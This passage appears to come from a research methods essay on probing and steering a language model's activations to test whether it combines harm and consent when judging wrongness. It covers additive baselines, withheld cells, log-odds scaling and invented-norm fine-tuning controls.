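Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem implies that a kernel model can use an interaction between harm and consent only in the first case. As a toy example, suppose harm adds 4 to an act's wrongness without consent and 0 with consent, bad intent always adds 2, and unfairness always adds 1. The agreed extraction, with good intent and a fair price, should then score 0.

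An additive baseline uses only the factor labels, not the activations. With one cell withheld, the best-fitting additive rule predicts 1.45 for the agreed extraction, because the three other cells with harm and consent lower its estimate. With four cells withheld, it predicts 4, the same as for an assault. A rule with an extra term for harm with consent would predict exactly 0 when one cell is withheld, but there would be no data to fit that term when four are withheld. Each readout therefore needs to be compared with an additive baseline fitted to the same cells.

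The readout can do better than the baseline even with four cells withheld, because the language model may already have combined the factors. Suppose its activations contain one direction for harm and another for unconsented harm. All harm in the 12 training cells is unconsented, so the two directions always appear together and either could explain the ratings. If they have equal strength, training that favours small weights gives each a contribution of 2. The readout then predicts 2 for the agreed extraction, where only the harm direction is present. A prediction halfway between the baseline and the right answer may therefore indicate that the model represents the interaction, even though harm alone fits the training data equally well.

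A second linear readout, trained on stories from all 16 cells, shows how much information such a readout can extract when no cell is left out. Both readouts should be trained on the same number of stories and tested on settings absent from their training. Agreement among human raters limits accuracy, because no readout can be expected to predict half of the raters' ratings much better than the other half's ratings do.

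| Readout with cells withheld | Readout trained on all cells | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| accurate with one or four cells withheld | accurate | the activations encode the effect of consent on harm in a form that carries over to the new pair |
| accurate with one, close to the additive baseline with four | accurate | the information is there, but the readout needs examples of the pair |
| close to the additive baseline with one or four | accurate | the interaction takes a different form in different cells, so examples from some don't help with others |
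| inaccurate | inaccurate | the model missed a factor, or a linear readout can't extract the combination |

A control pair would help with the second row. If people's ratings simply add bad intent and unfairness, a readout should still work after the researcher withholds all four cells that contain both factors. If it fails there too, the cause is probably something other than the interaction, such as losing a quarter of the cells.

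The researcher should also ask the language model for its own verdicts on the same stories. If a readout is accurate where the model's verdicts are wrong, the model contains the information but doesn't use it properly.

### Steering within the 16 cells

Joint steering can then test how the model itself combines the factors. The researcher starts from a story with a look, consent, good intent and a fair price, and adds the harm direction, the missing-consent direction, or both. The average difference between matched stories is a sensible amount to add, because it imitates a change that really occurs in text. If D is the change in the verdict score, the interaction is:

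D(both) − D(harm) − D(missing consent)

With the toy numbers, adding either direction alone should leave the score unchanged and adding both should raise it by 4, so the interaction is 4. If the model's rule is additive, the interaction will be 0. A negative value could mean that the directions interfere, as in the experiments on style, or that the score can't go any higher. If the model judges a real story with both changes correctly but steering doesn't reproduce that judgment, the directions probably don't capture everything the model uses.

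The choice of score can create a false interaction. Suppose each direction adds 2 to the log-odds of the answer "wrong", which start at −3. The probability of "wrong" rises from 5% to 27% with either direction and to 73% with both. In probabilities, the joint effect is 24 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate effects, even though the log-odds add exactly. Researchers should therefore report log-odds. They should also check for the pattern that no rescaling can remove, in which missing consent matters for the extraction but not for the look.

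Another check is to find the joint direction directly from stories with both changes and compare it with the sum of the single directions. The difference is the remainder described earlier, which is zero if the factors' contributions to the activation add up. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for personality.

### Exposure before the test

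The language model's original training text probably contains the withheld combinations, so success in the test wouldn't show that the model worked them out from their parts. Ai2 publishes the training text for its OLMo models, so a researcher could estimate how often each combination occurs and check whether accuracy is lower for the rare ones. Searching for words like "consent" would miss many relevant passages, so another model would have to classify a large sample of the text. Training a small model from scratch on text without a given combination would be a stronger test, but that model might be too weak to judge any of the stories well.

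The other option is to invent a norm. For example, in a fictional town it might be wrong to enter a house with a blue lantern unless the owner has "velled" the visitor. Fine-tuning would teach the model that velling also excuses borrowing the owner's tools and picking her fruit, but would leave out every story in which a velled visitor enters her house. Without the tool and fruit examples, the training stories would not determine whether velling excuses entry.

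The model might still succeed only because velling resembles permission. To test this, a second version of the town could reverse the norm, so that entering, borrowing and picking fruit are fine unless the owner has velled the visitor. The two versions have the same structure and amount of training, but only the first resembles consent. If the model generalizes equally well in both, it has learned to combine the parts from the training stories. If it succeeds only in the first, it is probably relying on what it already knew about consent.
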